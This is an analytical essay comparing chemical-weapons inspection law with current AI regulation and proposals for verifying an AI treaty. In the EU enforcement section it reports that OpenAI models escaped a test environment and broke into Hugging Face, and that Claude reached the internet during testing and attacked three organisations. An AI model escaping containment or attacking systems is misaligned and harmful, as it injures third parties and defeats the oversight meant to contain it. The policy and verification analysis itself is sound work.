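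GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, includes a table of inspections by country up to the end of 2002. The table leaves out Schedule 1 sites, many of which belong to governments.

| Country | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Unscheduled organic chemicals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 29 | 7 | 0 | 36 |
| United States | 31 | 0 | 3 | 34 |
| Japan | 24 | 8 | 1 | 33 |
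| China | 21 | 9 | 1 | 31 |
| Italy | 23 | 3 | 0 | 26 |
| France | 18 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| Britain | 12 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| All countries listed by GAO | 197 | 89 | 94 | 380 |

The 15 countries then in the European Union had received 142 of these 380 inspections, or 37 percent. Their share was probably higher before May 2000, when inspectors first visited an American industrial site. The United States then received 34 inspections in less than three years, almost as many as Germany had in more than five.

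None of the American inspections was at a Schedule 3 plant. The 80 percent threshold for mixtures might have contributed by reducing the number of plants that had to declare. A more likely reason is that the OPCW gave priority to plants awaiting their initial inspection, which at first included all the American Schedule 2 plants. Inspectors also visited only three American makers of unscheduled chemicals, whose products are not subject to the threshold.

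The American delay gave other governments an excuse to be late, but many would probably have been late anyway. Smithson noted in Issues in Science and Technology that about 30 of the treaty's 100 or so members had not completed their initial paperwork by the autumn of 1997, when the American declaration was only a few months overdue. In October 2003, more than three years after the United States had declared its plants, nearly a third of members had missed the deadline for their annual declarations.

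### How American officials treated inspectors

Smithson's 1999 essay gives the harshest account of inspections in the United States. Inspectors graded each host's cooperation as excellent, very good or good, and she reports that the United States consistently received the lowest grade. In one early inspection, the team brought the wrong electrical adapter. American officials would neither lend the inspectors one nor let them buy one nearby, because it would not have been approved equipment. On another occasion, officials turned back equipment because the name on its sealing tape differed from the one on the approved list.

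Other disputes were about what inspectors could check. Inspectors wanted to tag enough munitions to check the declared stockpile and follow it through to destruction. American officials proposed two tags per storage bunker and eventually agreed to three, even for bunkers that held two different chemical agents. They also refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of agent, citing safety. Smithson writes that they privately admitted the containers were not all equally full and that weighing them would have exposed errors in the American declaration.

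The 1998 Act cannot have caused this behaviour. The interviews Smithson cites for it took place in August and September 1998, before Congress passed the Act on 21 October. The inspections were also at government sites, mainly weapons depots, where there was no private firm to protect. The Senate's conditions were already in force, but none of these disputes was about a warrant or sending a sample abroad. One diplomat blamed a confrontational outlook left over from arms inspections with the Soviet Union.

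Her evidence is limited because most of her sources were anonymous and she cites only two interviews for the grades. But she describes specific incidents and reports that American officials conceded some mistakes. She also credits them with improving, since disputes became less frequent and the Americans later lent inspectors some equipment.

Tucker's account, from early 2001, is more relevant to firms because inspectors had by then begun to visit industrial plants. He reports that American officials drew the boundary of each plant site narrowly and restricted access so much that inspectors could not verify the absence of prohibited chemicals. If a company had declared one of, say, five production buildings behind the same fence, inspectors wanted to look into the other four to check that nobody was making nerve agent there. American officials, notably at the Commerce Department, replied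 that inspectors first had to identify a specific ambiguity.

According to Tucker, the companies were generally willing to compromise, but the officials were not. The OPCW retaliated by inspecting the same firms repeatedly, so the companies suffered for a position they had not asked the government to take. Some of the 34 American inspections in the table may have been these repeat visits.

Officials' choices seem to explain the dispute over which parts of a declared plant were open to inspection better than the statute does. By 2004 the two sides had settled it, as GAO reported, and Congress had not changed the Act's rules on warrants, samples, refusals or mixtures. If those rules had caused the dispute, it would have been hard to settle without amending them. The Act may still have contributed indirectly, because the government's liability for leaked secrets gave officials a reason to be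 stricter than the companies.

### What the audits found

The first companies to be inspected had few complaints. *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (Brock, 2000), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reported that the first seven believed they had protected their secrets while satisfying the inspectors that they were complying with the treaty. None reported bad publicity. Their costs ranged from $6,000 to $107,000, although GAO did not audit the figures and the companies had counted different things. One included the business it lost by shutting down during the visit.

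The companies mostly protected themselves in simple ways. One covered labels on pipes, another made sure control-room screens showed nothing sensitive, and several wrote summaries to replace raw production records. One company moved barrels of chemicals it considered irrelevant to a storage room that inspectors would not enter. This could hinder verification, because inspectors cannot ask to check barrels they do not know about. But the treaty itself gives firms some freedom to protect information in this way, so a plant in a country without an equivalent of the 1998 Act could have done the same.

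GAO's 2004 report is the broadest independent check on the critics' claims. It found that the OPCW had established a credible inspection system and had carried out nearly 1,600 inspections in 58 countries. Officials from three US departments and chemical industry representatives said Americans and inspectors cooperated, and the Defense Department said inspectors had good access. GAO did criticise members over their national laws, but its complaint was that fewer than 40 percent of members had made the acts banned by the treaty a crime.

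Much of this testimony came from the side being inspected, and American officials had little reason to tell Congress's auditors that they were obstructing inspectors. But GAO also interviewed OPCW officials and other countries' representatives, who said that inspections were going as planned. The OPCW commended GAO's draft, though it noted that some statements did not reflect its staff's views.

There is less evidence for the period immediately after Tucker wrote. Senator Helms had asked GAO for a full review of the OPCW's management, but when the auditors visited The Hague in May 2002, they were not allowed to meet the inspection or verification divisions. GAO's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons Needs Comprehensive Plan* (2002) attributes this restriction to both the OPCW and the State Department. The auditors had to limit their review mostly to the budget.

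Later figures show no sign of serious trouble. In its annual report for 2023, the OPCW (2024) recorded 196 industrial inspections and no "uncertainties", its term for doubts about compliance. Ten inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 116 the inspectors recommended that the country add information to its declaration. The report does not break these results down by country, so American inspections cannot be compared with others. The absence of uncertainties is also weak evidence of good access, because inspectors who see less of a plant are less likely to find a problem.

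### What did other countries copy?

Russia and South Korea also had chemical weapons to destroy and had been able to watch how the United States treated inspectors. Smithson reports that they repeated, almost word for word, the American reasons for limiting the tagging, sampling and analysis of munitions. India resisted letting inspectors use weighing equipment. As a member of the Executive Council, it had seen an American facility agreement that allowed inspectors to weigh only boxes of munitions. Smithson concedes that India might have learned of the American position another way.

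All three countries copied conduct at weapons depots. This weakened verification, but repealing the 1998 Act would not have undone the harm, because the conduct came before the Act. The copying was also selective. Smithson notes that Russian officials generally received inspectors well, helped them repair equipment and volunteered extra documents to support their declarations.

The evidence that other countries copied American law is weaker. Smithson, citing the *New York Times*, reports that by May 1998 two unnamed countries had told the OPCW's Director-General, José Bustani, that they would adopt the American ban on sending samples abroad. India enacted such a ban in 2000. Tucker wrote in 2007 that "other member states, including India" had followed the American condition, but he named only India. India's ban is not known to have stopped a sample from leaving the country.

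| Evidence of imitation | What was copied | Could the 1998 Act have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and South Korea limited tagging and sampling | Arguments used by American officials | No, it came before the Act |
| India resisted weighing equipment | Possibly an American facility agreement | No, it came before the Act |
| Two unnamed countries promised to keep samples at home | The Senate's condition of 1997, or the bill | Only as a bill |
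| India banned the export of samples in 2000 | Probably the Act | Yes |

A government can obstruct inspectors without a statute to copy. Syria refused a visa to the lead technical expert of an OPCW team examining its declaration, the main reason the full team could not hold consultations there between April 2021 and October 2023. Syria also kept a separate team, which investigates who used chemical weapons, away from the places the team wanted to visit. The OPCW does not mention any Syrian law in its account of these refusals.

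National laws do not seem to explain the lack of challenge inspections either. Tucker (2010) listed the reasons for it in *The Future of Chemical Weapons* but left out the President's power to refuse inspections, which he had once called the most damaging American exemption.

### Restrictions that members adopted together

The OPCW's members jointly imposed several of the limits on inspectors. At their first conference, in May 1997, they adopted a rule letting host governments copy inspectors' notebooks at the end of a visit. Germany, France and Japan had pushed hard for it. The OPCW's legal adviser concluded that the rule conflicted with the treaty, which makes inspectors' papers inviolable, but the Executive Council disregarded the advice in January 1998. Almost every country was asking for copies by mid-1999. By 2001 hosts could also copy the contents of laptops, cameras and video recorders,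 and could keep any recording device that they said still held unrelated data.

Smithson thought that letting host governments read inspectors' notes would discourage inspectors from recording the suspicions that matter most. An inspector might notice that a plant manager seems nervous about a locked room, and that the room has heavier ventilation than the declared process needs. She would normally write this down and discuss it with her colleagues, but she may leave it out if the host government will read her notes. A government can bar an inspector from future visits without giving a reason, and an inspector barred by several countries would be limited to work at headquarters.

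The same conference adopted the rule that inspectors normally test samples on site only for undeclared scheduled chemicals. The software that enforces this rule has four levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, the operator learns how many compounds matched the database but not what they are. The rule affects every on-site analysis in every member state, whereas the American ban matters only when inspectors want to send a sample abroad. They do not appear to have sent one abroad from an industrial plant.

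These rules probably limited inspectors more than the 1998 Act did. They apply worldwide and during ordinary visits, while the Act's strongest provisions take effect only if an owner or the President refuses an inspection. They also show that other countries wanted to protect their companies too. France and Germany, which threatened to stop inspections because the United States had not submitted its declaration, were also arguing that inspectors should be allowed to read company records on site but not take copies away.

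### Inspections lost to money and the pandemic

The largest measurable losses of inspections were unrelated to national restrictions. In 2001 the OPCW carried out 75 of 132 planned industrial inspections because it was short of money. In 2002 it carried out 85 of 132. It missed 104 inspections over the two years, three times the number carried out at American Schedule 2 and unscheduled plants up to the end of 2002. The OPCW completed its full programme again in 2003.

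When money ran short, the OPCW cut visits to industrial sites such as pesticide factories first, because it was free to cancel them and nobody reimburses their cost. By contrast, countries with chemical weapons reimburse much of the cost of inspecting their weapons sites, and inspectors must be present whenever a destruction plant is operating.

The United States was partly to blame for the shortage. In June 2002 it owed $1.4 million of the more than $2 million in unpaid reimbursements. American officials said they had trouble finding a budget to pay from. These late payments reduced verification, but the 1998 Act did not require the United States to pay late. GAO also found that the OPCW had underestimated its staff costs and counted on dues from 30 countries that had not paid for at least two years.

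The OPCW later reached 241 industrial inspections a year and stayed at that number from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020, when the pandemic began, and to 80 in 2021, then rose to 160 in 2022 and 196 in 2023. Over those four years, the OPCW made 446 fewer inspections than it would have at 241 a year. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from March 2026, the UK government still called for a return to 241 and treated this as a matter of resources.

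Sampling declined too. Inspectors took and analysed samples at 11 industrial inspections in 2015, six in 2019 and one in 2023. The American export ban cannot explain the decline, since it does not restrict analysis at the plant.

An American plant exempt under the 80 percent rule for mixtures avoids only a small chance of inspection in any year. In 2023 inspectors visited 8 of the 362 Schedule 3 sites that were open to inspection, or about 2 percent. At that rate the average site would wait 45 years for a visit. The rule also does not reduce the total number of inspections, which depends on the OPCW's budget. Inspectors will visit another plant instead.

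The OPCW loses the exempt plant's declaration, which it might have compared with other countries' records. If a German company ships a solvent containing 50 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical to Ohio, Germany counts the shipment under the OPCW's 30 percent guideline and the United States does not, so their records disagree. Of the 835 large transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that members declared for 2022, 592 showed discrepancies. These discrepancies involved 94 countries, so the American rule can explain at most some of them, and the OPCW does not say how many involved mixtures.

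### Would the treaty have passed the Senate without the protections?

Defenders of the protections can argue that inspectors would have had no access to any American plant if the Senate had rejected the treaty. Tucker, a critic of the exemptions, accepts that the Clinton administration agreed to them as part of a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification.

The OPCW would have lost a great deal if the United States had rejected the treaty. The United States paid about 22 percent of members' dues in 2002, and about a third of all inspections up to the end of 2003 took place there, mostly at plants that destroyed chemical weapons. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, so the weapons would probably have been destroyed anyway, but other countries would have had to trust the American government's account. As a member, the United States let inspectors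 verify the destruction until it destroyed its last declared chemical weapon in July 2023. Smithson, who opposed the exemptions, also thought the treaty would have been seriously undermined without American participation.

If countries would not have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention without these protections, the protections almost certainly left verification stronger than it would otherwise have been. It is harder to say whether they were necessary for ratification, and the answer differs from one protection to another.

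The argument that ratification required these provisions is strongest for the warrant requirement. The treaty passed with seven votes to spare, so it would have failed if eight of the 29 Republicans who supported it had voted against it. Warrants answered a constitutional objection to the treaty, so some form of warrant requirement was probably needed to win those votes. It is less clear that Republicans would have rejected the treaty over whether challenge inspections required a criminal or an administrative warrant.

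It is more doubtful that the sample ban was needed to win Senate approval, because the White House may have conceded it before Republicans insisted on it. The Senate did not vote on the ban separately, so nobody knows how many senators would have opposed the treaty without it.

The President's power to refuse inspections and the exemption for mixtures came with the implementing law, after the Senate had approved the treaty. These provisions could have been concessions made to win that approval only if Senate leaders had been promised a say over the law, which would fit Tucker's description of a deal. By 1998 the administration had another reason to accept both provisions. The United States was already violating the treaty by not declaring its industry, and another failed bill would have prolonged the violation.

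The need to win ratification ended in April 1997. Congress has not repealed the power of refusal or lowered the 80 percent threshold since passing the Act, though it could have done either at any time without reopening the Senate's resolution.

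## What do current AI laws say about inspection and company secrets?

No treaty yet sends international inspectors into AI companies. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI relies on its members to report on themselves. Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* cites a *Financial Times* report from November that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact but had failed to win over President Trump. An international inspector would therefore have no mandate to inspect an AI company today and would depend entirely on domestic law.

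AI laws on inspection and company secrets vary widely. The EU has given its own officials broad powers to examine AI models. The United States has no federal law that opens AI companies to inspectors, but in June 2026 it used export controls to restrict who could use two AI models. China has proposed export controls that might stop an inspector from taking a model out of the country.

### What can the EU demand?

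The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. These models can do many kinds of task, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

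The European Commission would normally start with documents. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it request the records that the Act requires a company to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself. The AI Office may also test the most powerful models to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, even if it does not suspect the company of breaking any rule. Neither article requires a court order.

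The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials testing an AI model to request access to source code, the computers that run the model, and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Officials may ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, provided this suits the purpose of the test. Weights are far more sensitive than a chemical sample, because anyone who copies them has the model, while a sample reveals at most part of a process. The regulation does not specify whether officials may keep a copy of the weights.

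The regulation also lets the Commission make the company switch off logging that would record what the officials do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the test require. A company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them. In chemical inspections, by contrast, host governments may copy the inspectors' notebooks. Switching off the logs also carries a risk, because if the model's weights later leaked, those logs might have been the best evidence of who took them.

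The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. Before doing so, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months and check their security arrangements. A company may object to an expert but has no veto. An international inspector could not easily gain access this way, because experts must keep what they learn confidential and so could not report it to a treaty organisation.

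A company that refuses to cooperate with a test risks a fine, but Article 92 of the EU AI Act does not let officials seize the model's weights. In an urgent case, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the EU market before formal proceedings begin.

### Who may enter the building?

Articles 91 and 92 do not mention entry to a company's premises. The European Union added a power of entry in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new power covers AI systems, which are the products built on models. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company developed both the system and the model, as with ChatGPT, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include some systems used by the police and banks.

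ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* sets out what officials may do during an inspection:

- enter the company's business premises in the EU;
- examine and copy records and data, whatever they are stored on;
- question staff and record their answers;
- seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires.

These powers resemble those EU officials have in competition cases, as Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* noted while governments were still negotiating the text. If a company obstructs an inspection, the member state must help, and may call in the police. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that would be up to €5 million a day.

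Officials need a judge's permission only where the member state's law requires it. The judge must decide promptly and checks only that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask why the AI Office suspects a violation and how serious it is, but may not demand its case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule whether the AI Office's decision was lawful.

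This is closer to an American administrative warrant than to a criminal one, even when officials suspect the company. The EU therefore allows inspections based on suspicion without anything like probable cause.

The power of entry has two important limits. First, it applies only to premises in the EU, and the American companies with the most advanced models have their headquarters and most of their researchers in the United States. To examine weights stored in California, the Commission would have to rely on remote access under Article 92 and the threat of a fine. Second, the power covers systems and not models as such. An unreleased model used only for research could fall outside both the power of entry and the power to run tests, although an inspector looking for dangerous work might care most about that model.

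The AI Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Unlike the US President's power to refuse chemical inspections, this exemption depends on what the AI is for, and no official has to invoke it. A commercial chatbot would therefore not be exempt merely because inspecting it was politically inconvenient.

### How does the EU protect secrets?

The AI Act's main confidentiality rule, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code and to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. They must also secure the data against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it. Chemical inspectors must also request only what they need, but deletion matters more under the AI Act because a digital copy is easy to make and can stay useful to a thief for months.

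*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the law also limits sensitive information to smaller audiences, who must keep it confidential. For example, the public gets a summary of what a company trained its model on, while regulators can see the technical documentation.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that companies could frustrate the law by claiming that basic facts about how a system works are trade secrets. The Commission's regulation of July 2026 partly addresses this risk in cases that could end in a fine. The Commission can make a company justify its claim for each document or passage, supply a version with the secrets removed and briefly describe what it removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission may disclose even genuine secrets if there is an overriding interest, but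 the company first gets a week to object.

A company accused of breaking the Act may need to see evidence that contains a competitor's secrets. The regulation normally allows only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to see the full documents, which they may not share with the company that hired them. A treaty organisation might face the same problem if one company's data helped to show that another was cheating.

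The AI Act gives companies no special right to compensation for a leak. A company could sue the EU under its general rules on liability, but it would have to prove that officials broke the law and caused the loss. The 1998 Act is more favorable to companies because it shifts part of the burden of proof to the government.

None of these rules provides for sharing secrets with an international inspectorate. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have agreed to protect it, but a treaty organisation is not a country's regulator. Information from an on-site inspection may be used only for the purposes of the Act, which do not include verifying a treaty. A treaty that the EU joined would take precedence over the Act, but officials would still need rules on what to hand over and to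 whom.

### How has the EU used these powers?

As far as is publicly known, the Commission has asked for information but has not tested a model or inspected a company's premises. The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies must answer by law, but the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

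Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how companies stop people, or the AI itself, from stealing a model. They also asked how much access companies give outside testers and how they monitor a model after its release. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions.

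In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of serious incidents involving their models. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

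These cases may test how far the law applies to a company's research. The AI Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly, but some legal experts doubt it.

In an open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the Commission to follow its questions with model tests and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies say about themselves, and asked the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

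### What can the US government demand?

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models before release. The commentary *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* says the review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and objects that the administration is classifying the details. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The centre argues that the order still lays the groundwork for a compulsory scheme, because it calls for a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous.

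Just Security points out that the President could not have imposed a licensing scheme through this order, because the order cites no statute that would allow one and Congress had not passed a new law. On paper, then, an AI company can turn the government away as freely as a chemical company can withhold consent from inspectors, and officials cannot respond to a refusal by seeking a warrant under the order.

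The government also had export controls, which the Commerce Department used on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure on Fable 5 a "chaotic" ban on its use by foreigners. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes this as evidence that the policy was not aimed at Anthropic alone.

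Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary form of licensing, imposed after the fact, and suggests that it had more to do with a feud between Anthropic and the administration over military uses of Claude. Whatever the motive, the episode weakens the claim that access is voluntary, because a company that knows the government can take its product off the market has a strong reason to agree to a review.

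The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. This is far more secretive than the 1998 Act, which keeps companies' data confidential but makes the rules for handling it public. Without access to the rules, other governments cannot judge how thoroughly the United States examines its AI companies or copy the good parts of the system.

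### What may firms withhold under state law?

California and New York rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company may remove information from the published version if necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the full version for five years.

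Large developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report serious safety incidents too, normally within 15 days. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 does not create inspectors or a right to enter a company.

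New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly lets companies remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

These laws would give an international inspector a starting point, much as declarations do under the chemical treaty. An inspector could check whether a company follows its published framework, and in California the full version should still exist. But neither law entitles a foreign inspector to see that full version, and the company decides, at least at first, what counts as a trade secret.

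A bill in Congress would go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that show certain warning signs. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to a November 2026 article in Reason magazine. Congress has not passed it.

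Officials could hardly enforce such a ban without examining what companies are training. Whatever the bill said, an administrative warrant would probably be enough for regular checks of every large computing centre, but officials would probably need a criminal warrant to search one company for evidence of a crime.

### Would export controls stop a foreign inspector?

Under the US Commerce Department's export regulations, revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Even letting the person see the technology can count. The regulations also treat international organisations as foreign. An AI company that cooperated with an inspection could therefore break the law by showing the inspector controlled technical data without a licence, even if the inspector never left the building.

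Whether a company needs a licence depends on what the government has chosen to control. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but in May it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The action against Anthropic showed that the department can still restrict particular models at very short notice.

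This risks conflict with the EU. If the Commission ordered an American company to give it access to a model's weights while the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using that model, the company would face a penalty whichever order it obeyed. No such conflict has occurred so far. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, a month before the Commission could enforce its demands.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that month that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

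Suppose an international inspector makes three requests at an AI company, first in San Francisco and then in Beijing. The Chinese column is based on a draft that could change, and the ministry has not explained how it would treat inspectors.

| The inspector's request | United States | China, under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| To put questions to the model over the internet | Normally allowed, but the government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 in June 2026 | Allowed |
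| To read unpublished technical data at the company | Needs a licence if the data is controlled | May need a licence if the technology is listed |
| To take a copy of the weights to a laboratory abroad | Needs a licence if the model is controlled | Probably needs a licence if the model is restricted |

Many leading Chinese models are free to download, so an inspector could study their weights without asking anyone. The draft would matter more for unreleased models and training methods, which a treaty inspector would most need to see.

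An export control is easier to adjust than the ban on sending chemical samples abroad, because officials can grant a licence for one inspection. The American regulations already include an exception that lets companies send many controlled items to the OPCW and the IAEA for official inspections without a licence. The Commerce Department could add a similar exception for AI inspectors. Until it did, the government could block an inspection by not issuing a licence, without having to announce a refusal.

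The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | US federal rules | California and New York | China's draft controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Officials may enter premises in the EU to check AI systems, with a judge's approval where national law requires it | No general power to inspect AI companies | No power of entry | Concerns exports only |
| Removal of material | Officials may copy records, and may demand access to weights | Exports of controlled models and data need a licence, even to a foreigner inside the country | Companies send reports to the state | Exports of restricted technology need a licence |
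| Refusal | A company that refuses risks fines | A company may decline a review, but the government can restrict its models | A company that fails to publish or report risks a fine | The government may refuse a licence |
| Coverage | General-purpose models and many systems built on them; research and military uses are exempt | "Covered frontier models", under an unpublished framework | The largest developers | 23 technologies; public ones are exempt |
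| Secrecy | Officials must protect secrets, take only what they need and delete it afterwards | The government has not published the framework | Companies may remove trade secrets from published documents | Aims to keep listed technology under Chinese control |

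## What might a law implementing an AI treaty demand?

A law implementing an AI treaty would have to answer the questions that Congress faced in 1998: how inspectors get in, what they may take away, who may refuse them entry, which sites the rules cover and who pays if a secret leaks. It would also have to make companies keep records that other countries can trust. Inspectors can find traces of a chemical in a pipe long after production stops, but a chip keeps no trace of earlier work once it moves on to something new, so without good records they could learn almost nothing about last month's training.

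### What would inspectors check?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, fears that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and has written a complete draft treaty to prevent it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing used to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs, and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. The cap is strict, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much computing.

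Under this draft, inspectors and the coalition's technical staff would check four things:

- chips: governments would register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), and inspectors would compare the register with what they find;
- computing: cameras, power meters and network sensors would show what the chips are doing, and staff could rerun declared work to see whether it gives the declared result;
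- training records: before a run above 10²² FLOP, a government would report the training code, the data and the expected computing, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve;
- model weights: the technical staff could ask for copies of the model saved during training, and test what it can do.

Other proposals also rely on visits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's. Seven would send inspectors to data centres, seven would keep a register of chip locations, and six would allow challenge inspections. Only four include cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and three include rerunning declared work.

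Much of the verification technology is unfinished. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The others use security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect states could get round these technical methods until research advances substantially. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judges that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort.

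National law gets much less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 Act as a precedent for binding private companies to a treaty, and propose that each country penalise banned research. Daley (2026) goes a little further in *Proving the Negative*, proposing that national law require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering.

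Several proposals borrow from the chemical treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the OPCW as its model and includes challenge inspections of sites suspected of exceeding a computing threshold. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, also want an inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. But they want unusual computing activity to trigger some inspections automatically, because governments are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector. The chemical treaty's challenge inspections have never been used, which supports their argument.

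The wording of an AI implementing law therefore has to be inferred from the record of chemical weapons laws, except where a named proposal covers the point.

### Where the chemical comparison fails

A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model at once and make more copies that the owner cannot recall, whereas a rival who obtained a chemical sample would still have to build a factory. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, draws the same contrast between weights and nuclear material, but notes that the weights of leading models can run to terabytes, which may make copying somewhat easier to detect.

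Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI capabilities advance every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical treaty's inspection rules have largely stayed the same since 1997. Most industrial chemical inspections concern substances with ordinary uses, so they overstate the difference when they argue that sarin has no civilian use whereas one cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The harder problem is that chemists can identify a compound, but inspectors have no comparable test for whether a model's abilities are dangerous. A cap on computing avoids that judgement by giving inspectors a number to check.

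AI could be easier to inspect than chemical plants in one respect, because software can prove some facts about data without disclosing the data. One method, confidential computing, uses special hardware to run an agreed program on encrypted files. The program releases only its result, with a digital signature to show that nobody changed the program. Chemical inspectors already use a crude version of this idea when their instruments report only matches with the OPCW's database. A program that tests for known violations would miss new kinds, just as those instruments miss chemicals that aren't in the database.

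There is some evidence that these methods work, at least when the parties cooperate. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by OpenMined, a non-profit, with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to one another. Harack thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but would not trust it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but these are far from verifying a whole treaty when a hostile state is trying to cheat.

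Tests that detect training from the outside are at a similar stage. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) begins to address this with measurements that include training hidden inside work declared as serving users. The measurements come from an Nvidia H200, whereas a large data centre has thousands of chips.

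Even a perfect proof covers only the data that someone supplies. It can show that a declared training run stayed under the cap, but not that the company has no second cluster.

### Entry: would inspectors need a warrant?

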